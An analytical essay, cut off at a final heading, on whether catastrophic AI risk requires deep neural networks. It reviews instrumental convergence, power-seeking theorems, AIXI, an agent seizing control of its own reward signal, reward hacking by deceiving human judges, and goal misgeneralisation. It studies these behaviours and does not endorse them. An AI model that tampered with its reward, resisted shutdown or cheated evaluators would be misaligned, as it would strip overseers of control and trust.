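# Does catastrophic AI risk require deep neural networks?

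## What counts as a deep neural network, and the two questions to keep apart

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Much of the early writing on the subject used the abstract terms of classical AI, such as agents, goals and plans, without assuming a particular kind of system. Deep neural networks then overtook the other approaches, and the arguments shifted to focus on them. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) noted that most earlier arguments had been abstract and set out to ground the case in how deep networks learn. Whether the risk is specific to deep networks or applies to any sufficiently capable machine is a separate question, and answering it first requires defining the terms.

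### How a deep neural network works

A neural network is a collection of simple calculating units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies every incoming number by the weight of the connection it arrived on, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. In slightly simplified notation, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) gives the output as x = f(Σ xₖwₖ), where the xₖ are the incoming numbers, the wₖ are the weights and f is the function. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. In a network that processes images, the first layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, and later ones to faces or whole objects.

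A network gets its weights through training, not from a programmer writing them by hand. The weights start as random numbers, and the untrained network is useless. Each training step runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer (the loss), and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This method is called gradient descent. For example, a single unit with one input of 2, a weight of 0.5 and no curve outputs 1. If the right answer is 3, the loss, taken as half the squared error, is 2. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4, so raising the weight reduces the loss. A step of a tenth of the slope moves the weight to 0.9, the output to 1.8 and the loss down to 0.72. Backpropagation efficiently computes that slope for every weight in a large network at once.

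A large language model is a deep neural network that developers train mainly to predict text. The right answers are already in the text, so no one has to label the data. Developers then train the model further, using chosen examples and rewards for good outputs, until it follows instructions and carries out tasks.

The rest is largely a matter of scale. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes an account in which a typical deep-learning system has hundreds of millions of weights. For language models, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from Transformer (the news outlet, not the network design), gives hundreds of billions. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International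 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The strongest systems of late 2026 are deep neural networks. Most leading general-purpose models use one kind, the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of the company's most capable large language model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading model whose weights anyone can download, describes a stack of transformer blocks. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely cited scorecard, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark. Companies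 disclose little about the insides of such models, so their classification rests partly on what their makers call them, though there is no serious dispute about it.

### AGI and existential catastrophe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, including work it was not designed for. Ngo and his co-authors give writing software, formulating scientific theories and running a company as examples. The label is contested. In September 2026 OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of an "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Whether Astra deserves the label matters little here, because it is a deep network, and its success or failure cannot show what a machine built on other principles would do.

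An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Permanent loss of control to AI systems would count even if everyone survived. A market crash set off by trading software, or an epidemic that killed millions and then ended, would be a disaster but not an existential catastrophe, because people could recover from it.

Some writers instead set the bar at superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond human ability. *For the Record* (2023), an anonymous post on the discussion forum LessWrong, does so on the ground that "AGI" has become too loaded a term, and proposes feats such as launching colony ships to other galaxies as the test. One commenter objected that the point of no return is what matters for decisions, and that it probably comes well before such feats. The objection is sound, because a system that could do most human intellectual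 work, at greater speed and in many copies, might take control of events without being able to launch such ships.

### Where deep learning ends

The full title of the post is "For the Record: DL ∩ ASI = ∅", which is set notation for the claim that deep learning and artificial superintelligence do not overlap. The post dates from the weeks after ChatGPT's release and makes two predictions. The weak thesis is that deep learning, including designs not yet invented, will not be enough to produce a superintelligence. The strong thesis is that the first superintelligence will have no deep-learning component.

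The writer gave a rule of thumb for which systems these predictions cover. A system counts as deep learning if it has at least millions of parameters, which start at random, sit in largely uniform layers and change under a simple algorithm such as backpropagation. Because the parameters start at random and the algorithm is simple, the system's abilities come from its training and not from a programmer's instructions. Because the layers are largely uniform, an engineer can learn little from the layout about which part does what.

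None of these conditions is enough alone. Gradient descent can also fit a linear regression, as *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) points out, and nobody calls that deep learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) mentions DeepForest, which stacks layers of decision trees and contains no neural network. The number of layers is the vaguest condition, because researchers have never agreed on how many make a network "deep".

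A commenter on the post rejected the whole exercise, arguing that every intelligent system is a special case of deep learning. They reasoned that intelligence consists of adjusting large networks of interacting parts, and that any cleverer structure would have to be built on this process.

If the reply is a definition, every intelligent system is deep learning. No invention could then count as an AGI of another kind, so there would be no such AGI whose dangers we could ask about. The label would also be uninformative, because it would cover both a reasoning program made of ten thousand hand-written rules and a language model with hundreds of billions of learned weights. An engineer can read the rules one by one, but nobody can read the weights that way. Rothschild similarly argues that almost any learning problem can be recast as learning from corrected examples, but that the recasting is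 trivial until it yields a system that actually learns.

The commenter anticipated the objection that the reply was empty and denied it, so it is fairer to read the reply as a prediction that whatever works will turn out to contain large adjustable networks. That may well be true, but checking it requires a narrower definition of deep learning that a future system could fail to meet, such as the rule of thumb. The commenter also allowed that the learning need not use backpropagation. Some arguments for risk depend on how today's networks learn, so they would not automatically apply to a large network that learned in another way.

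Another reply showed a gap in the post. The commenter gave the strong thesis less than a 15 per cent chance but would not estimate the weak one's probability without knowing how much non-deep machinery a system may contain and whether it must be a single network. Real systems are mixtures, and two more terms cover them. A non-deep-learning system is one whose general competence does not come from a trained deep neural network. A hybrid system combines a deep neural network with symbolic parts (explicit rules, programs, logical search) or probabilistic parts (explicit calculations with probabilities) that do a substantial share of the system's work. A rough way to apply both terms is to imagine removing one part and ask what general ability remains.

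### Hard cases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with web access, filters and other software. A language model that calls a calculator is a deep-learning system with a tool, because removing the calculator causes more arithmetic mistakes, whereas removing the network leaves only a calculator. The system would be closer to a hybrid if the tool were, say, a theorem prover that ran for hours and found the proofs itself, but there is no sharp boundary between the two classes.

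The systems that Yann LeCun proposes cause more confusion, because they differ from language models but are still deep neural networks. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", and his new company, AMI Labs, is pursuing an alternative. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and makes its predictions at that level, rather than predicting the next word or pixel. Layers of learned weights do both the compressing and the predicting. The aim is a world model, the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including the results of the system's own actions. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2, a version of this design, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before.

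Public debate often confuses the two departures. Transformer lists world models, pure reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) and neurosymbolic AI as rivals to today's approach, but in current practice the first two mostly run on deep networks, and only the third adds a different kind of machinery. Image generators and the models that steer Waymo's driverless cars are also deep networks but not language models. LeCun's scepticism therefore gives the 2023 post very little support, because he doubts one use of deep networks, while even the weak thesis in *For the Record* rules out all of them.

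PlaNet, an agent that Ngo and colleagues use as an illustration, is closer to the line between a deep network and a hybrid. One learned model represents the current state, another predicts the next state from the current one and an action, and a third predicts reward. A planner generates many possible action sequences and repeatedly refines those whose predicted results score best. "Deep network" is still a better label than "hybrid", even though PlaNet couldn't act without the planner. The planner is a generic search routine with no knowledge in it, and everything PlaNet has learned about its world and about what counts as success is in trained weights.

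In a program searcher guided by a small network, the search matters more than the network. Program induction means searching for a short program that explains some given examples and then applying it to new cases. The number of possible programs is enormous, so a designer may train a network to suggest which ones to try first. The search would still work in principle without the network, only far more slowly, but the network can't produce answers without the search. This system is a hybrid, and the solution it returns is a program that a person can inspect. It would still refute the strong thesis, because the writer ruled out even a few network layers that pre-process images. If the guide had only a few thousand weights, it would fall short of the rule of thumb, and the whole system would count as non-deep-learning.

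Spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses instead of continuous numbers, may or may not be deep networks. Spiking describes how units communicate, while the classification depends on the layers and the learning. A spiking network with many layers trained by gradient descent is a deep network, but one with few layers and connections that change by some local rule is not. Networks with loops are harder to classify because they behave like very deep networks when laid out step by step in time. Schmidhuber measures depth along the chain of connections that learning can change, so a network that learns only in its final connections has a depth of one, however complex the rest of the network is.

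An emulated brain would be a software copy of a particular person's brain. It would easily pass the size test, but its connection strengths would come from a scan instead of a random start followed by training, and its competence would come from evolution and a human life. It therefore wouldn't be a deep learning system, though it would count as a deep network under the commenter's broad view. Brain-like AGI is different because it uses the brain's main learning and decision principles without copying any individual. Engineers could build it with or without deep networks.

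### Capability and danger

Whether AGI could cause a catastrophe without deep networks depends on two questions. One is whether a system that doesn't use deep learning could become capable enough, and the other is whether it would be dangerous if it did. The risk from such systems is the chance that someone builds one multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given that it exists. If those chances are 10 and 30 per cent, the risk is 3 per cent. It is also 3 per cent if they are 60 and 5 per cent. The first case is a reason to watch for an unexpected breakthrough, and the second is a reason to find out which few designs go wrong.

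PlaNet illustrates why a system's ability alone doesn't determine how dangerous it is. Its model of how the world responds accounts for much of its skill, while its model of reward determines what it uses that skill for. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the reward model is systematically biased, improving the world model can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Conversely, a planner with a badly stated goal does little harm if it can only play board games.

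So a yes to the capability question doesn't settle the danger question. A rule-based system might match human experts in every field but only return proofs for people to check, and its danger would then depend mostly on what people did with the proofs. A yes to the danger question also doesn't show that anyone can build such a system. In the 1970s, researchers turned doctors' knowledge of bacterial infections into hundreds of if-then rules, but they left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. The resulting program was easy to read and narrow, and neither trait is evidence that a far more capable successor would be safe.

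A confident no to the capability question also deserves some suspicion. Rothschild quotes a philosopher who wrote in 2002 that there were principled reasons why networks of this kind could not explain structured thinking, a claim that now looks wrong. That mistake is a reason to examine what each family of systems can do before ruling it out, though it doesn't show that the next dismissal is wrong too, and symbolic methods have had decades to prove themselves.

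## Arguments for catastrophic risk that do not mention architecture

The early, abstract case for catastrophic risk concerns agents in general, meaning anything that has a goal, predicts the results of its actions and picks the actions that serve the goal. The case applies to an AGI with or without deep networks, provided the premises are true of it. How the machine works affects whether some of these premises are true, but not others.

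### The premises

The argument is that if someone builds a system more capable than people, and it plans towards goals that differ from ours, it will try to keep the power it has and gain more, because power helps with most goals. If people then fail to correct it in time, the system ends up in permanent control.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises a longer version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful, goal-directed systems affordably and will have strong incentives to do so. He also holds that aligned systems, whose goals match what people intend, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. He argues that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, and that the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power,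 which will be an existential catastrophe. Much of this argument concerns economics and human choices, not machine design.

The conclusion is only as likely as all the premises being true together. If each of the five premises in the shorter version had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 33 per cent chance.

The premise of superior capability concerns what a system can do, so it does not depend on how the system works internally. The system must have the right abilities, however. A theorem prover far better than any mathematician would not qualify if it could neither plan in the physical world nor influence people.

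Whether a system plans towards goals, by contrast, depends on how it is built. A chess engine searches for moves that lead to a win, whereas a program that sorts loan applications by fixed rules doesn't search for anything. Even a system that plans may do so only within a narrow domain. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside its search space. The program considers board positions, and no legal move stops someone from pulling the plug. The premise therefore requires a planner whose world model includes the machine itself, the people around it and the off switch. Engineers could include such a model in a neural, symbolic or probabilistic system, or leave it out of any of them.

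How a system's goals come to differ from ours depends most heavily on architecture. A deep network acquires its goals, if it has any, through training. A programmer writes down a hand-built planner's goal, and the mismatch comes from whatever the programmer forgot to include. An emulated brain might start with the values of the person it was copied from.

Whether people could correct the system depends partly on features that all software shares, such as speed and ease of copying, and partly on how well they can read it. An engineer can look up a written goal and understand it, but may still not foresee how a clever planner will achieve it.

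The remaining premise, that power helps with most goals, appears to depend only on the logic of means and ends. Most of the theoretical work concerns this premise.

### Omohundro's drives

The broadest claim comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that certain tendencies will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". He named neural networks, genetic algorithms, theorem provers, expert systems (collections of specialists' if-then rules) and Bayesian networks (diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others). He called the tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that a goal-seeking system will try to understand and improve itself. It will turn its goals into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and protect that function from change.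 It will also protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro usually explains the drives with a chess-playing machine. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his website Self-Aware Systems, a chess robot resists an engineer who tries to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. By the same reasoning, the robot should try to get resources, copies of itself and better algorithms if they would lead to more or better chess.

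Omohundro's claim applies broadly partly because he counts a system as AI only if it has goals that it tries to achieve by acting in the world. The claim therefore covers every design that can pursue goals in the world. A medical expert system that answers a question and halts falls outside the definition, so it is not a counterexample. A system that should take some action to further its goals will take it only if it reasons well enough to notice that the action would help, which is why Omohundro restricts the claim to advanced systems.

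### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom split the case into two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he argues that such skill can serve any goal. For example, a superintelligence might want only to calculate the decimals of pi.

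Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reply to the hope that a clever enough machine would see that harming people is wrong and stop. His argument is compatible with the existence of moral facts. Even if understanding those facts would motivate any fully rational being, a system could be superb at planning and still lack a faculty needed to understand them. However, the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and Bostrom states that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. He adds that a simple goal is probably easier to build in than human-like values. Unlike the thesis, that claim depends on how the system is built. It is plausible for a planner with a hand-written objective, but much less obvious for a system that learned from human writing.

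His other claim is instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals would be useful across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People fill out tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

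Bostrom also describes cases where instrumental convergence fails. Acquiring knowledge takes resources, so an agent that can consult a reliable expert may not want more knowledge of its own. A sea squirt larva no longer needs part of its brain once it has attached permanently to a rock, and digests it. Agents that face equally powerful rivals may gain too little from expansion to pursue it. The argument is strongest for a single superintelligence that faces no serious opposition and can easily get resources. Even if such an agent wanted only 32 paperclips, it might never stop acquiring resources, because it could always use more to check again that it had made 32.

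The paperclip case assumes that any increase in the probability of success, however tiny, is a reason to act. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. A designer could build an agent that treats a 99.9 per cent chance of success as good enough, and this agent would stop counting its paperclips once it reached that threshold.

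### The power-seeking theorem

Bostrom's case is informal, and critics suspected that it projected human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves step by step through a set of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. A policy specifies an action for every state, and the optimal policy collects the most reward. A reward t steps away is weighted by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1.

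Suppose an agent has two exits. One leads to shutdown, where it remains for ever. The other leads to a hub, from which it can go on to A, B or C and remain there for ever. Draw every state's reward independently from the same distribution, say evenly between 0 and 1. After rescaling, the shutdown route is worth

r(shutdown)

and the hub route is worth

(1 − γ) × r(hub) + γ × the highest of r(A), r(B) and r(C).

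With little discounting, say γ = 0.99, the reward at the hub has only 1 per cent of the weight, so the best policy goes to whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be that state, so the best policy avoids shutdown three times in four. If γ were close to 0, only the next reward would matter, and shutdown would be best half the time. With little discounting and nine end states beyond the hub, the best policy would avoid shutdown nine times in ten.

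The theorem doesn't depend on random rewards. The rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders, and shutdown gets the 3 in only six of them. Turner and colleagues say an action tends to be optimal if, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the action as favour the alternative. They prove that this holds when the options the action leads to contain a relabelled copy of the alternative's options, under some further conditions on how the two sets connect. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so almost any other part of the environment contains a copy of it.

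They define a state's power as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. In the example, as γ approaches 1, the power of shutdown approaches 1/2, which is the average of one draw, and the power of the hub approaches 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three draws. In a version of Pac-Man without the usual scoring, optimal play still tends to avoid the ghosts, because death leads to a single final screen, while a living player can reach thousands of situations.

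The result is not a tautology, because a more powerful state is not always the best choice for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues constructed a case in which a state with a power of 3/4 is the best choice for only a third of reward functions, although the alternative has a power of only 2/3. The agent can reach three final outcomes from that state, but a shorter path leads to two of them, so the agent does better on the shorter path unless the third outcome is the best.

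The proof depends on the structure of the environment and makes no assumption about how the agent computes its policy, so it applies equally to a lookup table and a neural network. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, an earlier paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, uses a similarly general model to support Omohundro's claims about resources, though the result applies only insofar as such simple models match reality.

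### AIXI, an ideal agent with no neural network

The clearest example of a powerful agent without a neural network is theoretical. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, defined AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. It has no layers, no weights and no training phase. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward.

It begins with every computer program that could describe how the world responds to its actions, and discards those that contradict what it has observed so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter explanations count for more. AIXI then picks the policy with the highest weighted total reward up to some horizon:

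best policy = the π that maximises Σ 2^(−length of q) × V(π, q)

The sum runs over the surviving programs q, and V(π, q) is the total reward that policy π would earn if q were the true description of the world.

Suppose that two programs are consistent with AIXI's observations, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Going left earns 5 if the shorter program is true and nothing otherwise, which averages 4. Going right earns 3 under the shorter program and 9 under the longer one, which averages 4.2. AIXI goes right, even though left is better under the more likely program, because right earns much more under the less likely one.

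Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can check every possible program, but researchers have built limited approximations. AIXI matters here because its capability does not depend on a particular architecture. Given enough time, it would learn to do well in a vast range of environments, and its definition gives human welfare no weight unless that welfare affects its reward.

AIXI also does not fit neatly with Omohundro's account of AI systems that protect themselves. Every hypothesis AIXI considers is a program, but AIXI is not computable, so no hypothesis can describe it exactly. It treats its own decision-making as outside the world, and might not foresee that an accident could destroy the machine it runs on. A real system would need a better model of itself to protect itself reliably.

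### Why an agent might take over its own reward

Hutter also co-authored *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which argues that agents that plan for reward would be dangerous. The argument starts from an ambiguity in what a reward means. In the paper's example, a box shows a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The designers want the agent to improve the world. The agent has to work out from experience what produces reward, and everything it has seen is consistent both with reward being the number on the box and with reward being the number the camera sees.

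As long as the camera points at the box, the two explanations predict the same rewards. The agent can test them by holding a card that says "1" in front of the lens. If the reward jumps to 1, only the explanation about the camera fits. The best long-run plan is then to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. The agent could always make this slightly more certain by using more energy, building better defences or removing anyone who might take the card away. People would object, and they need some of the same energy.

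The argument needs several assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands when an experiment is worth its cost.
- It has no strong built-in preference for the interpretation its designers intended.
- Testing the two interpretations costs little.
- Its range of actions is wide enough for some way of taking control of the reward to exist.
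- If such a way exists, a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat people who try to stop it.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a Towards AI blog post on the paper, notes that the assumption about actions fails for an AI that can take few actions, and that internet access could allow many complex ones. In The Decoder, an online magazine, the researchers write that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

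The assumption about interpretations is plausible for at least one non-neural design, AIXI. A program that describes the world and outputs the number on the box differs only slightly from one that outputs the number at the camera. If the program matching the designers' interpretation were five bits shorter, AIXI would give it 32 times the weight of the other, but one easy test could still refute it. Other designs might avoid the problem. For example, a programmer with a hand-built world model might write the goal as a fact about the box and use no reward signal, although the machine would still learn about the box through a camera that it could fool.

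The argument faces a different objection when applied to deep networks. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. In training, reward changes a network's weights, and the resulting network may pursue something else or nothing in particular. The objection is much weaker against a system that explicitly predicts reward and searches for plans that produce more of it, as AIXI does by definition. The reward argument may therefore fit some systems without deep networks better than it fits today's language models.

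Cohen and colleagues also discuss several remedies and have concerns about all of them. Engineers could make the agent value only rewards in the near future, train it to imitate people, make it averse to risk or have it infer what people want from their behaviour. They could also use quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one. None of these remedies is specific to neural networks.

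### From "useful" to "catastrophic"

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that catastrophe follows. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals doesn't sacrifice all the rest for one. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that a wide range of agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. That is a much stronger claim than that power would be useful to them, or that they would seek some of it.

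The point is right, but how much it helps depends on the system's design. The bank example works because people have many values that restrain one another. AIXI maximises a single quantity, and a planner with a hand-written utility function has only the values its programmer thought of. Such systems could still be harmless, but only because of a well-chosen objective, a short planning horizon or limited powers.

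Thorstad also doubts that serious misalignment is likely. He grants that designers could easily get a goal dramatically wrong if they had to write it as a simple formula, but argues that advanced systems need not receive goals in so crude a form. In one often-repeated example, a machine told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours in order to run more trials. When Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, a language model, it refused and gave the moral reasons. The refusal is evidence that language models understand ordinary moral reasons, but it is weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do, because a verbal refusal in a chat is an easy test to pass.

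The reply also depends on deep learning. Language models learn a great deal about human values from text. An AGI built another way would need some other source of that understanding, and without one it might need exactly the hand-written formula that Thorstad calls dangerous. His best reason for optimism about today's systems therefore does not apply to every AGI.

Thorstad objects to the theorem by imagining that the single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it does nothing except, say, count sheep. By the theorem's logic, most reward functions now favour Dreamland. If the example above had 100 such states in place of one shutdown state, the best end state would lie beyond the hub only three times in 103. Either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would value all these states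 about equally because counting one sheep is much like counting another. Thorstad finds the second more plausible, as most readers presumably do. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will choose, and the original shutdown argument loses its support too.

He also argues that an agent maximises the reward function it has, so the fact that most rearrangements of that function would favour staying switched on is little evidence of what this agent will do. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, acknowledging that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also say that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others, and their claim that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture.

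In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to test convergence. He supposed that a superintelligence's desires are random and found that rationality still favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and keep more choices open for later. He concluded that these tendencies support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. The preference for leaving less to chance could favour removing people, because they are unpredictable, but it could also discourage a takeover, because the attempt is a gamble.

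*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes even the claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. A chess robot that accepts a new interest in checkers may play less chess, but it may not be irrational.

Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, took a middle position in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He found some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but argued that it may predict little, because one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The worry is therefore stronger for systems that nobody has yet observed than for the modest ones that people could most easily test.

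### Ideal agents and real ones

All the theorems so far concern agents that make no mistakes, and every real agent makes some. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks involve information the agent can't see. They also give an example in which an agent's imperfection reverses the prediction. An agent can go left, where two outcomes are easy to reach, or right, where there are three. Two of the outcomes on the right each require finding one particular action among 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, and every other action leads to the third. A perfect agent has more power on the right, but any agent we could build would be better off on the left because it would never find the rare actions.

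Later work has weakened the assumption that agents act optimally. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. According to *The Veto Variable*, Turner and a co-author showed that the tendency to seek power appears in a broad class of decision-makers that designers can redirect from one goal to another by changing a parameter. It adds that the results still describe tendencies across many possible goals, not facts about any particular agent, so the extension answers the complaint about optimality but not Thorstad's complaint about counting.

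A system can fall far short of optimal and still defeat the people trying to stop it. The best chess engines play imperfectly, but no human can beat them. But a chess engine knows every rule of its game, while a takeover requires good predictions about people, institutions and machinery. A search-based planner might find a nearly optimal plan according to its own model and still fail because the model was wrong.

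A better argument for shutdown avoidance than the counting arguments starts from the content of a system's goal. If the goal concerns the outside world over a long period, the system's continued operation will usually help achieve it, so the system has a reason to avoid being switched off if it can represent that event. This holds for a rule-based planner as much as for a deep network. The reason can still be weak, and another goal, such as obeying its operators, can outweigh it. A system whose goal can be finished, and which then halts, may have hardly any such reason.

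Two planners might use the same search algorithm and no neural network. One plans tomorrow's deliveries for a warehouse, models only roads and parcels, and halts once it has printed the routes. The other runs a company for decades to maximise profit. It has access to bank accounts and the internet, and its world model includes regulators, rivals and the engineers who can switch it off. The general argument gives almost no reason to fear the delivery planner. It does apply to the company planner if that planner is capable enough, and it would then matter a great deal whether the planner's written objective gave any weight to people outside the company.

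## Arguments for catastrophic risk that rely on deep learning

A planner with a harmful goal might seek power whether or not it contains a neural network, but the general argument does not explain how it would acquire that goal. Ngo and colleagues offer an explanation for AGI developed by a particular method. Developers train a network to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge its outputs and further training favours the kinds they liked. Ngo and colleagues argue that a far more capable system trained this way could learn to exploit its judges' mistakes, form goals its developers never intended and seek power to achieve them.

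Several separate claims about deep networks support the conclusion that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Each relies on some feature of how developers build these networks, so we can check whether it holds for other designs by identifying that feature and looking for it in them.

### Weights that nobody can read

Developers can't tell what a network will do by reading its trained weights, and Ngo and colleagues call current networks effectively black boxes. Nobody can formally verify that such a network will behave as intended, so developers rely on tests and informal analysis. Opacity doesn't cause harm by itself, but it means developers can't find a bad goal by inspecting the network and have to wait for bad behaviour.

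A small set of hand-written rules keeps the safeguard of being readable. Neural networks are unreadable because they are large and no person chose their parts, but other systems can have both features. A genetic algorithm, which copies and mutates candidate programs and keeps the best, can produce working code that no programmer understands. A Bayesian network with ten million fitted probabilities would also be too large for a person to understand, although each number would have a stated meaning.

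Formal verification has a further limit that applies to any architecture. A proof needs an exact statement of what the system must do. An engineer can state exactly that a lift must not move with its doors open, but nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means to leave humanity's prospects intact. Engineers therefore could not prove that an AGI would do so, even if they could fully read it.

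### Goals that come from training

Training with human feedback rewards whatever the judges approve of, which may differ from what they want. Ngo and colleagues describe a case where researchers trained an agent to grab a ball with a claw. The agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, and the judges rewarded it because this looked like a grasp. Penalties don't reliably solve the problem, because penalising the misbehaviour that judges notice also favours misbehaviour that is harder to detect.

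Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of this training method, thinks the problem is already serious. In the lectures *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He says that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

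None of this requires a deep neural network. Any system that changes itself to raise a score faces the same pressure if fallible judges assign the score. A program that only kept a table of possible moves and their average ratings would also learn to block the camera if that were one of its moves.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two problems that a trained system can have at once. The outer alignment problem is to match the training objective to what the programmers intend. The inner alignment problem is to match the goal the trained system pursues to the training objective. A planner with a hand-written goal has only the outer problem.

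### Goal misgeneralisation

Inner alignment can fail even when the training objective is correct. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same rewards, and nothing in training favours the intended goal. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may go to a door, go to a red object or get lost.

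Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment with the same structure. Agents earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box used up one key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key always helped. When researchers made keys outnumber boxes, the agents continued to collect keys skilfully, though they could no longer use most of them.

This is goal misgeneralisation. It is more worrying than ordinary failure outside the training conditions, which leaves an agent useless, because the agent with the keys is still competent. However, the evidence comes from toy environments. Ngo and colleagues cite a larger example, InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions. It gave competent answers to questions about committing crimes, which its developers had not intended, but goal misgeneralisation is only one possible explanation.

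The failure occurs because the examples fit more than one goal, so it can occur in any system that infers its goal from examples. Program induction could even make it more likely in the maze. A searcher that prefers short programs would choose the wrong goal, "go to the red thing", over "go to the door", because testing for a colour takes less code than recognising a door. Its designers could correct the error more easily than people who train networks, because they could read the test for red in the program and then add a blue door to the examples.

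### Learned optimisation

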